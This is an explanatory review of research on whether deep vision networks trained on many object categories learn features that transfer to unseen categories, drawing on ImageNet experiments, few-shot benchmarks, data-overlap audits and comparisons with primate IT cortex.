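# Do deep networks trained on many object categories learn features that work for categories they never saw? Evidence from machine vision and visual cortex

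## What does it mean for learned features to transfer to unseen categories?

A deep neural network for object recognition is a program that takes in the pixels of an image and outputs a guess at what the image shows, using millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. For a new task, engineers usually start with a network already trained on a large, general collection of photographs, keep most of it, and train it to recognise the kinds of object they care about, which the original collection may have left out. This reuse is called transfer. A category, or class, is a kind of object, such as "tiger cat", that someone trains or tests a network to recognise. Seen categories are those whose labels were used to train the network, and all others are unseen.

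### From pixels to features

A network receives an image as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. The classic design for vision, the convolutional network, passes this grid through a stack of layers. Yamins explains in *An Optimization-Based Approach to Understanding Sensory Systems* that each layer performs a few simple operations in sequence. It slides a set of small templates over its input and takes a weighted sum at every position, which is large where the input resembles the template. It then sets weak responses to zero, pools neighbouring responses by taking their mean or maximum, and rescales the result. Each layer's output is the next layer's input, so later templates match combinations of earlier patterns over increasingly large areas of the image. After training, the templates in the first layers look like edge detectors, though nobody designed them to, while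 those in the middle layers are much harder to describe.

A feature is the response of one unit inside the network to an image, and the responses of a whole layer form a feature vector. In the network that Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues published in 2012, the layer before the output has 4,096 features. Newer vision networks cut the image into patches and process it differently, but they also end in a feature vector. The largest network in *DINOv3*, a family of vision models from Meta (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025), has 6.7 billion weights and the same number of features, 4,096.

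The last step is a classifier, and it is surprisingly plain. For each category $c$ it holds one row of weights $w_c$ and an offset $b_c$, and computes a score from the feature vector $f$:

$$\text{score}_c = w_{c,1} f_1 + w_{c,2} f_2 + \dots + w_{c,n} f_n + b_c$$

The network's final layer scores each category, and the network picks the category with the highest score. With 1,000 categories and 4,096 features, this layer has about 4.1 million weights, arranged in one row per category. Without these rows, the network is a function from images to vectors and has no fixed list of categories. New rows give it a new set of categories, but they work only if the vectors differ in ways that separate those categories, which the network's design doesn't guarantee.

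The weights in the earlier layers come from training. Supervised training compares the network's scores for each image with a category label and adjusts every weight to reduce the error. Self-supervised training uses no labels and takes its targets from the images themselves. DINOv3, for example, learns to give matching outputs for ten crops of a photograph, two large and eight small. A second objective trains it to reconstruct the features of individual patches.

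### ImageNet and WordNet

Much of the evidence on transfer comes from one collection of photographs, ImageNet, which takes its categories from WordNet, a database of English. WordNet groups words into sets of synonyms, each standing for one concept, as Miller, Beckwith and colleagues explained in *Introduction to WordNet* (1993). It links each concept to a broader one, so the nouns form a tree. For example, a cow is a placental, a placental is a mammal, a mammal is a vertebrate and a vertebrate is an animal.

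The full collection, usually called ImageNet-21K, has 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories. In *ImageNet-21K Pretraining for the Masses*, Ridnik, Noy and colleagues (2021) found one photograph of a cow labeled "cow" and another labeled "animal", and some categories with ten images or fewer. When they dropped every category with under 500 images, they removed about half the categories but only 13% of the images.

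ImageNet-1K is the cleaner subset of ImageNet that most networks of the 2010s trained on. It was created for an annual contest, which Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) document in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. It has 1,000 categories, none of them an ancestor of another in WordNet. There are 1,281,167 training images (between 732 and 1,300 per category) and 50,000 validation images. The organisers collected candidate images from search engines and paid online workers to vote on whether each one showed the category. In a check of 1,500 test images, they found 5 errors.

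In the first year of the ImageNet contest, the organisers drew categories at random and removed the obscure ones. In 2012 they replaced 90 categories with dog breeds to make the contest harder. The resulting 1,000 categories, known as ImageNet-1K, include about 120 dog breeds but, as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out, only three kinds of person: groom, baseball player and scuba diver. Papers very often use "seen categories" to mean this lopsided list.

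### The standard test

Take ImageNet-1K away from ImageNet-21K and more than 20,000 categories remain, with images that the same project collected from the web and labelled in much the same way. Sariyildiz, Kalantidis and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Generalization in Visual Representation Learning*, built a test on that remainder. Its steps are the usual ones:

1. Train a network on the seen categories.
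2. Freeze it, meaning that no weight inside it changes from here on. Run the images of the unseen categories through it and store the feature vector of each one from the layer just before the classifier. These are frozen features.
3. Fit a linear readout, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the frozen features, on labelled images of the unseen categories.
4. Score the readout on new images of those categories (here 50 per category) and report the share it gets right.

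To choose unseen categories, Sariyildiz and colleagues excluded every ancestor of a seen category. For example, they excluded "cat" because "tiger cat" was in the training set. They also excluded all kinds of person, categories with too few images, and any category that had another eligible one beneath it. From the remaining 5,146, they made five sets of 1,000 ordered by semantic distance, which is how far a category lies from the seen ones in WordNet. They fitted a readout for the seen categories in the same way as for the unseen ones, so that the accuracies are comparable.

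The procedure also takes little compute, because each image goes through the large network only once. *CanViT* (2026), a paper on active vision, saved DINOv3's features to disk and trained its readouts on the saved vectors.

Fine-tuning continues to train the network's own weights on the new task instead of freezing them. In *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?*, Huh, Agrawal and Efros (2016) replaced the last layer of an ImageNet network with one for 397 kinds of scene and continued training on scene photographs. Fine-tuning usually gives higher accuracy and is often the better choice for practical work, but it is weaker evidence about the original features. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) preferred linear readouts in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* because fine-tuning adapts the features to each new dataset, which can hide their flaws.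 A linear readout has little room to compensate for such flaws, but it can underrate the features, since a network may hold the needed information in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

### A small example

Suppose a network has only three features, which happen to respond to stripes, long snouts and foliage. (Real features seldom have such tidy names.) The new categories are the okapi, a relative of the giraffe with striped legs, and the tapir, a stout animal with a long snout. Neither was in the training set. Three photographs give these vectors:

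| Image | Stripes | Long snout | Foliage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Okapi in a forest | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Okapi in a zoo yard | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Tapir in a forest | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.7 |

The score is stripes minus snout, with weights (1, −1, 0) and no offset. A positive score means okapi and a negative score means tapir. This rule classifies all three correctly without training the network on either animal.

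Now suppose foliage were the only feature. The okapis have values of 0.7 and 0.3, and the tapir's 0.6 falls between them, so no weight and threshold can separate the okapis from the tapir. A feature basis is a fixed set of features from which weighted sums can read out many different categories. It supplies the directions in which categories differ, and if it lacks the direction that distinguishes a new category, no readout can recover it.

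New categories still need labelled examples because the features don't determine which direction goes with which name. Suppose only the two forest photographs had labels. The weights (0, 0, 1) with an offset of −0.65 classify both correctly, scoring the okapi +0.05 and the tapir −0.05. But this readout depends only on foliage, so it scores the zoo okapi −0.35 and misclassifies it as a tapir. A label on the zoo photograph would have ruled out this readout.

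The problem gets worse with thousands of features. Barring coincidences, $n$ features can split any $n+1$ images into two groups in any way, so a readout on 4,096 features can fit 4,097 images even if the labels are random. Accuracy on the images used for fitting therefore proves very little, and the test has to use new ones. Because a few images are so easy to fit, few-shot learning, which means learning a new category from a handful of labelled examples, is a demanding test of the features. Sariyildiz and colleagues ran this test with 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 images per category.

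The weights for a new category can also come from text instead of labelled images. Radford and colleagues trained CLIP, which has an image network and a text network, on 400 million images from the web with their accompanying text. Training pushes the vector for each image towards the vector for its own text and away from those for the other texts in the batch. To add a category, one writes a phrase like "A photo of an okapi", and the text network turns it into a vector that serves as that category's row of weights. This is called "zero-shot" classification.

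Using the category names instead of labelled training images, CLIP got 76.2% on ImageNet-1K. Averaged over many datasets, naming the categories worked about as well as fitting a readout to the same features with four labelled images per category. Radford and colleagues' explanation is that a photograph contains many things, any of which could be the one meant, whereas a phrase specifies which. Words can also be ambiguous (a "boxer" may be a dog or an athlete), and on flower species and satellite images, naming the categories worked less well than using one labelled image of each.

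### How much "transfer" claims

The most modest claim is that learned features outperform hand-designed ones. Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, tested this on 1,960 composed images of seven kinds of object that varied in position, size, angle and background. Two hand-built models of early visual areas stayed near chance and a more elaborate one did slightly better, while three deep networks did far better. This is strong evidence for learning over hand design, but it provides little evidence about unseen categories, because ImageNet also contains many cars, fruit and animals.

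A bigger claim is that one set of frozen features serves most unseen natural categories nearly as well as the seen ones. Whether this holds might depend a good deal on the training labels. ImageNet-1K has a single label for all traffic and street signs, and a readout on CLIP's features beat one on the best ImageNet network by 14.7 points at telling German traffic signs apart. Radford and colleagues suspected that training with one label for every sign encourages a network to discard the differences between signs. They didn't test this, and CLIP differs from the ImageNet network in other ways too.

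The strongest claim is that the features form a universal basis from which any visual category can be read out. Siméoni and colleagues come close to it when they write that a single frozen network can serve as a "universal visual encoder". They mean that it handles a range of tasks, including finding and outlining objects, and on several of these their frozen network beat specialised, fine-tuned systems. But one of their comparisons fits a narrower claim, because how well the features covered species depended heavily on the training images. They trained the same kind of network on raw web images and on a curated mix. Accuracy on iNaturalist, a benchmark of plant and animal species, was 70.1% with the raw images and 87.0% with the mix. On ImageNet-1K, the scores were much closer, at 84.8% and 87.2%.

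### Two senses of "unseen"

A category can be unseen because its label was never used in training, or because the training set had no pictures of that kind of object. The first is a much weaker condition. Huh and colleagues trained a network on all the ImageNet-1K images but with only 127 broad labels, such as "monkey" in place of the separate species. They then identified each image's fine category from the labeled image with the most similar feature vector. Accuracy was only about 15% lower than for a network trained on the fine labels. However, the network had already trained on images from all the fine categories under broader labels, so those categories were unseen only in the weaker sense.

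Sariyildiz and colleagues' test comes closer to the strong sense because it removes both the category and its ancestors, but the separation isn't perfect. An ImageNet photograph has only one label even if it shows several objects, so an object from an unseen category may well appear in the background of a photograph labeled with a seen one.

Few categories are unseen in the strong sense for models trained on web images. Radford and colleagues gathered CLIP's data with 500,000 search queries and made sure these included every WordNet concept, and hence the ImageNet categories. Siméoni and colleagues included ImageNet-1K and the full ImageNet, without labels, in DINOv3's training data, and used their 17 billion Instagram images partly to find more pictures like those in chosen benchmark datasets. So when a readout on DINOv3 does well on an ImageNet category, the network has already seen that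 kind of object, though without its label.

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, took 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets and counted how often each one appears in five large web collections. CLIP models' accuracy on a concept rose by a roughly constant amount each time its count was multiplied by a constant factor, so steady gains needed exponentially more pictures. The trend held when they removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test images. They concluded that much apparent zero-shot ability comes from the test concepts being in the training data. Because the trend depends on the logarithm of the count, which is undefined at zero, it describes rare kinds of object better than ones that were never pictured. Networks whose training set is small enough to control give cleaner evidence about unseen kinds.

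### The same question in the brain

Primates recognise objects with the ventral stream, a chain of visual areas that runs from V1 through V2 and V4 to IT (inferior temporal) cortex. *Computational modeling of the neural representation of object shape* describes a progression from V1 neurons, which respond to simple oriented line segments, to neurons in the front part of IT, which respond to whole objects or faces, largely regardless of position and size. Cadieu and colleagues note that a linear function of IT responses is often enough to tell an object's category. Yamins describes IT as a common visual feature basis, since simple decoders can read category, position, size and pose from the same neurons, which they cannot do reliably from V1 or V2. This is the same linear readout, with neurons in place of network units, and it raises the question engineers ask about networks. A monkey learning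 a new kind of object might need only a new readout from an unchanged IT cortex, like a frozen network, or its IT neurons might have to change, as in fine-tuning. Neuroscientists can use deep networks to test this by comparing the features of a network whose training categories they know with recordings from the animal.

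## Can a network recognise categories it was never trained on?

A network can recognise categories it was never trained on, usually with some loss of accuracy. The loss grows as the new categories become less like the trained ones. The experiments that established this date from 2013 to 2020. Their networks were small, and current ones do far better, but their training sets were small enough for the researchers to control which categories they held out.

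### Frozen features against hand-made ones

Before deep networks took over, most recognition systems trained a classifier on hand-designed features, such as summaries of edge directions in small patches. Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013), in *DeCAF*, replaced those features with the frozen responses of a network trained on ImageNet-1K. They used Krizhevsky's design, which has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers, where each unit takes a weighted sum over the whole layer below. The last of these, layer 8, gives the category scores. They trained linear readouts on features from layers 5, 6 and 7, because they expected earlier layers to hold little information about meaning.

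*DeCAF* reports results on Caltech-101, a set of photographs of about a hundred kinds of object, using a readout trained on 30 labelled images per category. Layer 6 scored highest, at 86.9%, compared with 84.3% for a system that combined five hand-designed features. Layer 7 was a point or two behind layer 6, and layer 5 reached only 77.1%. With one labelled image per category, the readout scored 33.0%. On a set of bird species, a plain readout on layer 6 scored 58.8%, compared with 56.8% for the best earlier method, which used the birds' body parts. Computing the features separately for each body part raised the score to 65.0%.

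The SUN-397 test was further from the training task, because its 397 categories are scenes such as "abbey" and "diner", while ImageNet's labels are for objects. The frozen features got 40.9% accuracy, against 38.0% for a combination of many hand-designed features. These margins are modest, and the older systems had no access to ImageNet's million images, as Donahue and colleagues point out for Caltech-101. So part of the advantage comes from the extra data.

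The widest gap came on a test that changed the camera but kept the categories. The Office dataset has photographs of the same kinds of object, such as mugs and scissors, from Amazon product pages, a digital SLR camera and a webcam. A readout trained on the SLR photographs and tested on the webcam ones got 91.5% with layer 6 features and 38.8% with SURF, a popular hand-designed feature. When trained on the Amazon photographs and tested on the same webcam ones, it got 52.2% and 11.1%. Robustness to such changes is useful, but it differs from transfer to new categories.

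Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014), in *CNN Features off-the-shelf*, applied the same method to a wider range of tasks, chosen to be progressively less like ImageNet classification. They fitted a linear readout to 4,096 features from OverFeat, a publicly released network trained on the 1,000 ImageNet categories. In a second version, they added cropped and rotated copies of the training images and applied a simple rescaling to the features.

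| Task | Best hand-built system | Frozen features | Frozen features, extra image copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kinds of object (Pascal VOC) | 71.1 | 73.9 | 77.2 |
| 67 indoor scenes | 64.0 | 58.4 | 69.0 |
| 200 bird species | 56.8 | 53.3 | 61.8 |
| 102 kinds of flower | 80.7 | 74.7 | 86.8 |
| 9 attributes of people, such as wearing glasses | 69.9 | 70.8 | 73.0 |

(Scores are percentages: accuracy for scenes, birds and flowers, and average precision, which rewards ranking the right images first, for the other two.)

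The plain features did worse than the specialised systems on scenes, birds and flowers, and did better only with the extra copies. But the specialised bird system was trained with the positions of the birds' parts, and the flower system first separated the flower from its background. Razavian and colleagues also used the features, without a readout, to find other photographs of the same building or object. The features beat the best systems in their comparison on Paris landmarks, but did much worse on Oxford buildings (68.0 against 81.7) and slightly worse on sculptures.

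Neither team controlled which categories the network had already learned. Razavian and colleagues say that ImageNet is "more-or-less a superset" of Pascal VOC, so the first row of the table mostly measures performance on familiar kinds of object in new photographs.

### Cutting ImageNet in half

In 2014 Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, added a control that earlier work lacked. They randomly split the 1,000 ImageNet categories into two halves, A and B, each with 500 categories and about 645,000 images, and trained an eight-layer network of Krizhevsky's design on each half. The network trained on B reached 62.5% accuracy on B's categories, the baseline for the comparisons that follow.

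They then copied the first $n$ layers of a trained network, gave the remaining layers random weights, and trained the result on B. They did this for every $n$ from 1 to 7, over four random splits. If a network built with layers copied from the network trained on A matches the baseline, those layers work as well for B's categories as for A's.

Accuracy could drop for two reasons, however. The copied features may be too specialised for A, or the splice may have broken what Yosinski and colleagues call co-adaptation. Neighbouring layers learn together, so a lower feature may be useful only in combination with particular features above it. Once the upper layers are reset and the lower ones frozen, training may not recover that combination. Copying layers from the network trained on B itself separates the two causes, since those features can't be specialised for the wrong categories.

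| Copied layers come from | Copied layers are | Accuracy on B, compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| B | frozen | Equal for $n$ = 1 and 2, lower for 3 to 6 (worst at 4 and 5), nearly equal at 7 |
| A | frozen | Almost equal for 1 and 2, slightly lower at 3, clearly lower for 4 to 7 |
| B | fine-tuned | About equal throughout |
| A | fine-tuned | Higher, by 1.6 points on average |

In the middle of the network, most of the loss in performance comes from broken co-adaptation. At layers 6 and 7, the network with layers from B has almost recovered but the one with layers from A has not, so most of the loss there comes from specialised features.

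The case $n = 7$ is the standard test described earlier. Only the eighth layer, a linear readout, is new, and it was fitted on roughly 1,290 labelled images per category. Accuracy was around 54%, 8 points below the baseline, on 500 categories where guessing gets 0.2%. This is probably the most direct early answer to whether a network can recognise categories it was never trained on.

Early layers transfer with almost no loss because the features they compute are useful for nearly any photograph. Practically every network trained on natural images, with or without labels, learns edge detectors and units for patches of colour in its first layer. An edge detector learned from trucks works just as well on spaniels. Each unit in the last layer stands for one category and is useless for the rest, so features have to become specific somewhere in between. Training a network only to separate 500 categories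 does not require it to preserve differences that don't help separate them, and later layers can have discarded more of those differences.

Surprisingly, fine-tuned networks, which started from A's layers and then continued training on B, performed better than networks trained on B alone, by 2.1 points on average when at least five layers came from A. Longer training doesn't explain the gain, because networks that started from B's own layers trained for just as long without it. Some effect of training on A's 500 categories remained after 450,000 further training steps on B. People had mostly used transfer where labelled images were scarce, but B had 645,000.

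### Man-made against natural

Random halves of ImageNet resemble each other, so *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* also reports a repeat of the experiment with halves chosen to be as different as possible. According to its supplement, 522 of the 1,000 categories fall under "artifact" in WordNet and 410 under "organism", with no overlap. The researchers assigned the remaining 68 by hand, counting pizza and bagels as man-made and strawberries and volcanoes as natural. That gave 551 man-made categories and 449 natural ones.

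With seven frozen layers, accuracy now fell 25 points below the baseline instead of 8, but features from the opposite half still beat random ones. When Yosinski and colleagues froze layers with random weights, accuracy dropped quickly over the first two layers and was near chance from the third onwards. They note that the network with three random layers failed to train properly and might have done better with different settings. Donahue and colleagues had found random weights about as good as hand-designed features on smaller tests, so the performance of random features probably depends on the size of the task.

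All of these results come from one network design. Each network took nine and a half days to train, so there were few repeats per layer, and the broad pattern is more reliable than any single data point.

### A few images of a new category

Yosinski and colleagues trained their readout on over a thousand images per new category. Few-shot learning allows one or five, and it usually uses a base/novel split, in which the network trains on base categories and is tested on novel categories that share no labels with them. The most common version, miniImageNet, has 100 randomly chosen ImageNet categories with 600 small images each, split into 64 categories for training, 16 for adjusting settings and 20 for testing. In each round of the test, the network gets one or five labelled images from each of five novel categories and must decide which of the five a new image belongs to, where guessing would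 be right 20% of the time.

By 2020 researchers had developed dozens of specialised methods for recognising new categories from a few labelled images. Most were forms of meta-learning, which trains a network on thousands of small simulated tasks so that it will adapt quickly to a new one. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification*, instead used ordinary training to teach a network to tell all the base categories apart. They then froze the network and fitted logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, to the few labelled images of the new categories.

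With one labelled image per category, this method scored 62.0% on miniImageNet, compared with 62.6% for MetaOptNet, a leading meta-learning method with the same size of network. With five images, it scored 79.6% to MetaOptNet's 78.6%. Its lead was larger on tieredImageNet, a bigger benchmark, at 69.7% to 66.0% with one image. Training a second, identical network to match the first one's outputs as well as the labels added two or three points.

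In the broader Meta-Dataset test, a network trained on 712 ImageNet categories was evaluated on ten collections, including 130 held-out ImageNet categories, handwritten characters, fungi and traffic signs. Logistic regression on the network's frozen features averaged 68.0% accuracy, compared with 60.9% for the best of seven earlier methods, chosen separately for each collection. Logistic regression beat the best earlier method on every collection except aircraft.

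Two smaller comparisons suggest where the advantage came from. Tian and colleagues' network reached 62.0% one-image accuracy on miniImageNet when trained on one large task, but only 58.5% when trained on many separate small tasks with a shared set of features, so having to separate all the base categories at once seems to produce better features. An earlier team fine-tuned its network on the handful of labelled images and got 57.7%, while the same design with frozen features got 61.1%, so changing the network with so few images did more harm than good.

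### The same measurement in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still run the strict version, with no overlap between base and novel categories, as in *Depth-guided Geometric Adaptation for Few-shot Image Classification* (Miao, Talavera and colleagues, 2026). Scores have risen a lot. *IPEC* (2026) gets 84.0% on miniImageNet with one labelled image, using the same type of small network that got 62.0% in 2020. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because IPEC keeps refining its representation of each category during the test.

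The advice against fine-tuning has held up less well. In *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared methods on ten datasets and found that fine-tuning the whole network works about as well as much more elaborate methods, without overfitting. The choice of pretrained network mattered most, which was also Tian and colleagues' main point.

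For large models with frozen features, the nearest equivalent is the test of generalisation from base to novel categories in *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026). Its networks, including CLIP, had already trained on captioned web images, so "novel" means only that the categories were new to the readout. *Seeing Before Naming* (2026) states the same limitation for its novel concepts, and notes that showing a concept was absent from the original training would require a separate audit of the data. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) reports that such audits are rarely possible because the makers of these models tend not to disclose all their training data.

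One way around this is to invent the categories. *What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026) uses synthetic concepts, each defined by a shape, a texture or a pattern, and provides one positive example and a few negative ones. Frozen features from CLIP, DINOv2 (the predecessor of DINOv3) and SigLIP, another image-text model, all scored about 0.61, where 0.5 is chance. They scored 0.70 to 0.75 when shape defined the concept, and 0.60 or less for texture and pattern. GPT-6.1 Terra, a model that handles both images and language, scored 0.89. The frozen networks could use only overall visual similarity and had no way to infer from the negative examples which property mattered. Their low scores therefore show that frozen features with a simple similarity rule can perform poorly on a new category, but not that the features lack information about texture or pattern.

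Real species can also be hard to recognise. In *BioCLIP 2*, Gu, Stevens and colleagues (2025) tested several networks on ten species-recognition tasks with one labelled image per category. A network trained on ImageNet-21K's labels averaged 38.1% and DINOv2 averaged 47.3%, compared with 2.2% for guessing. BioCLIP 2 averaged 64.1%, but it had trained on 214 million pictures of organisms, so it had probably seen many of the test species. The gap was much wider on one insect task, where DINOv2 scored 8.7% and BioCLIP 2 scored 74.6%.

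### How new were the new categories?

Most of the held-out categories in the controlled experiments had close relatives in the training set. ImageNet-1K contains 13 members of the cat family, from the tabby to the cheetah, and Yosinski and colleagues point out that a random split puts six or seven of them in each half on average. A network that has learned to tell lynxes from leopards already has most of the features it needs to recognise jaguars. miniImageNet's categories were also drawn at random.

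Two other benchmarks used by Tian and colleagues suggest how much this matters. Both split the 100 categories of small photographs in CIFAR-100 into training and test categories. CIFAR-FS splits them at random, while FC100 keeps related categories on the same side. With one labelled image per category, the same method scored 71.5% on CIFAR-FS and 42.6% on FC100. Some of that drop may be because FC100's test categories also resemble each other, and five similar categories are harder to tell apart whatever the network trained on.

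The ImageNet benchmarks gave the opposite result. tieredImageNet also keeps related categories on the same side of the split between training and test, yet the method scored higher on it than on miniImageNet, 69.7% against 62.0%. But tieredImageNet has 351 training categories to miniImageNet's 64, and many more training images. Huh and colleagues varied the number of training categories, and Sariyildiz and colleagues later varied semantic distance while keeping the training set fixed. The few-shot benchmarks differ in both, so a higher score could come from more training categories or from closer ones.

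## Does training on more categories make the features more general?

Training on more categories usually makes a network's features more useful for new tasks, but the gain is smaller than most researchers assumed in the mid-2010s, and much of it probably comes from the extra photographs that come with the extra categories. Researchers at the time usually credited ImageNet's success to its 1,000 categories. Many of these look alike, such as the dog breeds, and researchers thought that learning to separate them forced a network to learn features useful for almost anything. Huh and colleagues tested that explanation in 2016 and found little support for it, though later experiments with larger networks support it rather better.

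Adding categories can change a training set in three ways. It can make the labels finer while the photographs stay the same, as when someone replaces "dog" with the names of 120 breeds. It can add new kinds of object, such as flowers. It can also make the set larger, because each new category brings its own photographs. ImageNet-21K has about 22 times as many categories as ImageNet-1K and 11 times as many photographs, so comparing networks trained on the two doesn't show which change caused any difference in their features.

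### Merging ImageNet's labels

Huh and colleagues trained AlexNet, the eight-layer network that Krizhevsky and colleagues published in 2012, on altered versions of ImageNet-1K. They then fine-tuned each network on three other tasks. Two are from the PASCAL VOC benchmark. One is to find objects of 20 kinds and draw a box around each, and the other is to recognise what a person is doing. The third task is to classify scenes in SUN-397, the benchmark used in the *DeCAF* tests. The score for finding objects is mean average precision (mAP), computed here by ranking boxes instead of images.

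To change only the labels, they kept all 1.2 million photographs and merged categories using the WordNet tree. Repeatedly joining categories that share a parent gave sets of 918, 753, 486, 79 and 9 categories. Cutting the tree at a fixed distance from its root gave a set of 127.

| Training before fine-tuning | Finding objects (PASCAL, mAP) | Scenes (SUN, % correct) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 categories | 58.3 | 52.2 |
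| Same photographs, 127 categories | 55.5 | 48.7 |
| None (random weights) | 41.3 | 35.7 |

Training on ImageNet with all 1,000 labels raised scores by 17 points on objects and 16.5 on scenes. Training with 127 labels raised them by 14.2 and 13, about four-fifths as much. Compared with the full 1,000, training with 486 labels lowered scores by 1.7 points on objects and 0.8 on scenes but raised them by 0.6 on actions. Training with 918 or 753 labels gave higher scores than the full 1,000 on both scenes and actions. Huh and colleagues suggest that too many categories may make features less general, but these differences are small and each scene score comes from a single run.

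The merging was also uneven. Of the 127 labels, 65 were already among the original 1,000 categories, so the other 62 covered the remaining 935, about 15 each.

Huh and colleagues found that a network trained on 127 labels could still tell most fine categories apart. They also tested the reverse, whether training on fine labels teaches a network the broad groups, by comparing its accuracy at naming the group with its average accuracy on the group's members. The network's mistakes tended to stay inside the group for mammals, birds and fruit, but not for tools and home appliances, presumably because a toaster looks very different from a washing machine. The researchers suggested basing labels on visual similarity, which WordNet's groupings by meaning only partly reflect.

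### More categories or more images of each?

A fixed number of photographs can be divided among many categories with a few images each, or among fewer categories with many images each. Huh and colleagues compared the two at three dataset sizes. In the "fewer categories" columns, each category has 1,000 images.

| Photographs | Objects, fewer categories | Objects, 1,000 categories | Scenes, fewer categories | Scenes, 1,000 categories |
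|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 57.1 | 57.0 | 50.6 | 49.7 |
| 250,000 | 54.8 | 52.5 | 45.7 | 46.7 |
| 125,000 | 50.6 | 49.8 | 42.2 | 42.3 |

Going from 500,000 photographs to 125,000 lowered the score by 6.5 to 8.4 points. How the photographs were divided among categories changed it by at most 2.3 points, and even that difference is doubtful, because elsewhere the paper reports 54.6 rather than 52.5 for 1,000 categories with 250 images each. The difference may be small partly because the researchers chose the smaller sets of categories at random. A random 125 categories from ImageNet still include animals, vehicles, tools and food, so the comparison changed the number of categories much more than the range of things pictured.

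*On the Trade-off of Intra-/Inter-class Diversity for Supervised Pre-training* turns this choice into a formula. The 2023 paper assumes that the best ratio $x$ of categories to images per category stays the same as a dataset grows. With $K$ categories of $n$ images each, $K/n = x$ and $Kn = N$, the total number of photographs, so

$$K = \sqrt{xN}$$

A collection 100 times larger should then have 10 times as many categories, each with 10 times as many images. The researchers compared this rule with a direct search for the best number and with a curve fitted to their results. The three methods picked different numbers of categories but had similar error rates. The only method with noticeably different error rates was using 1,000 categories for every dataset size. The exact number therefore seems to matter little within a broad range.

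Below that range, the number of categories matters a lot. *Self-Supervised Prototypical Transfer Learning for Few-Shot Classification* (2020) reduced the 64 training categories of miniImageNet and compared a network trained on labels with one trained without them. With fewer than 16 categories, the label-trained network did clearly worse. With so few labels, it has to treat many visibly different photographs as the same thing. For the network trained without labels, removing whole categories had nearly the same effect as removing the same number of photographs at random, which suggests that the label-trained network did worse mainly because it had too few labels.

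One recent comparison does favour keeping all the categories. *Prompt the Unseen* (2025) studies models in which a small trained layer translates image features into a form a language model can use, and tests them on labels missing from that layer's training. At every size from 50% of the data down to 1%, removing photographs evenly across all labels gave better results than dropping whole labels, and an even cut to half the data reduced performance very little. An important difference from the AlexNet experiments is that the small layer gets no further training on the new labels, whereas Huh and colleagues fine-tuned every network on its new task, which gives it a chance to repair gaps.

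### Which kinds of object?

A network might do well on PASCAL only because ImageNet already contains PASCAL's cats, cars and chairs. To check, Huh and colleagues removed every ImageNet category that matches one of PASCAL's 20, which left 771. A network trained on those scored 57.8, compared with 58.3 for the full set. A network trained on Places, a collection of scene photographs, scored 53.8. ImageNet labels for the target objects were unnecessary, but the training images probably still included some of those objects, since people and chairs appear in the background of many ImageNet photographs. Fine-tuning also used labelled examples of all 20 PASCAL categories.

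They then asked whether extra categories always help. They divided ImageNet's categories into two groups of 522 and 478, trained one network on a single group and a second network on both, then retrained only the second network's last layer to recognise the first network's categories. When the division was random, the network trained on both groups did better. A random division can put related categories, such as huskies and poodles, in different groups, so a network trained on both can learn about one partly from the other.

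In what they call the minimal split, no category shares an ancestor with any category in the other group down to the fourth level of WordNet. One group is mostly inanimate objects and the other mostly living things. For either group, the network trained on both did worse than the one trained on a single group. When they retrained every layer for 420,000 steps, the inanimate group did benefit from the living one, but not the other way round. They tentatively attribute this to people often appearing in photographs of clothing and buildings, while the living group's photographs contain fewer of the other group's objects. Yoo and colleagues similarly reported in 2026 that related categories helped and unrelated ones did not.

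A second explanation is that AlexNet was too small. The layer before its output has 4,096 features, and using some to tell fire trucks from ambulances may leave fewer for dogs. Huh and colleagues caution that they relied on this one network and that deeper ones might behave differently. They also suspect that PASCAL and SUN are too similar to ImageNet to be a hard test, and that a better test would use much less fine-tuning, or none.

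### Training on all of ImageNet

In *Big Transfer (BiT)*, Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues (2019) trained one copy of a 928-million-weight network on ImageNet-1K and another on all of ImageNet-21K, then fine-tuned both on the same tasks.

| Fine-tuned on | Trained on ImageNet-1K | Trained on ImageNet-21K | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 97.51 | 98.91 | 1.40 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 86.21 | 92.17 | 5.96 |
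| Pets (cat and dog breeds) | 93.97 | 94.46 | 0.49 |
| Flowers (102 kinds) | 89.89 | 99.30 | 9.41 |

(Scores are percentages correct.)

The gains on flowers and CIFAR-100 are larger than the 3.5 points AlexNet gained on scenes from having 1,000 labels instead of 127, while those on CIFAR-10 and pets are smaller. ImageNet-1K has many dog breeds but hardly any flowers, while ImageNet-21K has many plants. ImageNet-21K probably helped most where it had images of things that ImageNet-1K lacked. Copies of test photographs don't explain this pattern. The supplement to *Big Transfer (BiT)* reports 335 near-duplicates of the flower test images in ImageNet-21K, and removing them left the score at 99.5%. On CIFAR-100, removing near-duplicates lowered the score from 91.2% to 90.7%.

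Kolesnikov and colleagues also trained on JFT-300M, an internal Google collection of about 300 million photographs. It has 18,291 categories, fewer than ImageNet-21K, and about 20% of its labels are wrong. The network trained on it still did better than the ImageNet-21K network on all of these tasks, scoring 96.62% on pets and 93.51% on CIFAR-100. Training on some 20 times as many photographs therefore improved the results with a similar number of categories, although the two collections also differ in the kinds of object they contain.

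Network size mattered too. Kolesnikov and colleagues found that more data could hurt a network that was too small for it, and that both had to grow together. This may partly explain why AlexNet gained so little from extra categories.

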